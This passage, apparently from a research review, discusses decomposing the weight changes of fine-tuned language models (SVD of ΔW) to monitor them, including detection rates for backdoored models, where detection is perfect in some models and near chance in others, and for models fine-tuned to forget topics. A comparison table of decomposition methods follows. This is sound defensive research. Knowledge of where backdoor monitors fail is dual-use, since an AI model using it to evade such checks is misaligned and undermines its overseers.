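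The monitor also worked on two of three models fine-tuned to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and computer security in the third.

The variant closest to a test of ordinary SVD decomposes the fine-tuned weights without first subtracting the base model's weights. It detected backdoors perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others, so access to the base model matters a great deal. It is also unclear how much the MLP contributes, because the detection rates combine MLP and attention matrices, and the one direction studied closely comes from an attention layer.

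The number of directions on a subject is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changed a model's behavior on that subject. Zhong and Raghunathan used a language model to label the directions and found 26 about emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B, 2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1 in OLMo 7B. Given suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%, so Llama used them less than OLMo despite having more emoji directions. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the sampled fine-tuning data for OLMo, but none of OLMo's directions were labelled as political.

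A leading direction of ΔW also needn't be new to the model. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) examined matrices from randomly chosen layers of LLaMA3-8B before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. The largest singular values grew and the rest hardly changed. If fine-tuning only multiplies the first SVD term by 1.1, the first singular vectors of ΔW are the same as those of the base matrix. Comparing the leading singular vectors of ΔW with those of the base matrix helps distinguish a direction that fine-tuning strengthened from one it added.

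The methods differ most in what they need and in how they handle the activation function:

| Method | Data needed | Training needed | Limit on components | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of each matrix | none | none | d per matrix | ignored |
| Single neurons | none | none | d_ff per layer | kept, one neuron at a time |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | none, unless an autoencoder supplies the output directions | a bilinear model | d per output direction | absent; the product of the two inputs is exact |
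| VPD | text | yes | chosen in advance | stays in the model during testing |
| ASPD | text | yes | chosen in advance | outside each decomposed matrix |
| Transcoder | text | yes | chosen in advance | replaced by a trained substitute |
| SVD of ΔW | the base model's weights, plus text for monitoring | none | rank of ΔW | ignored |
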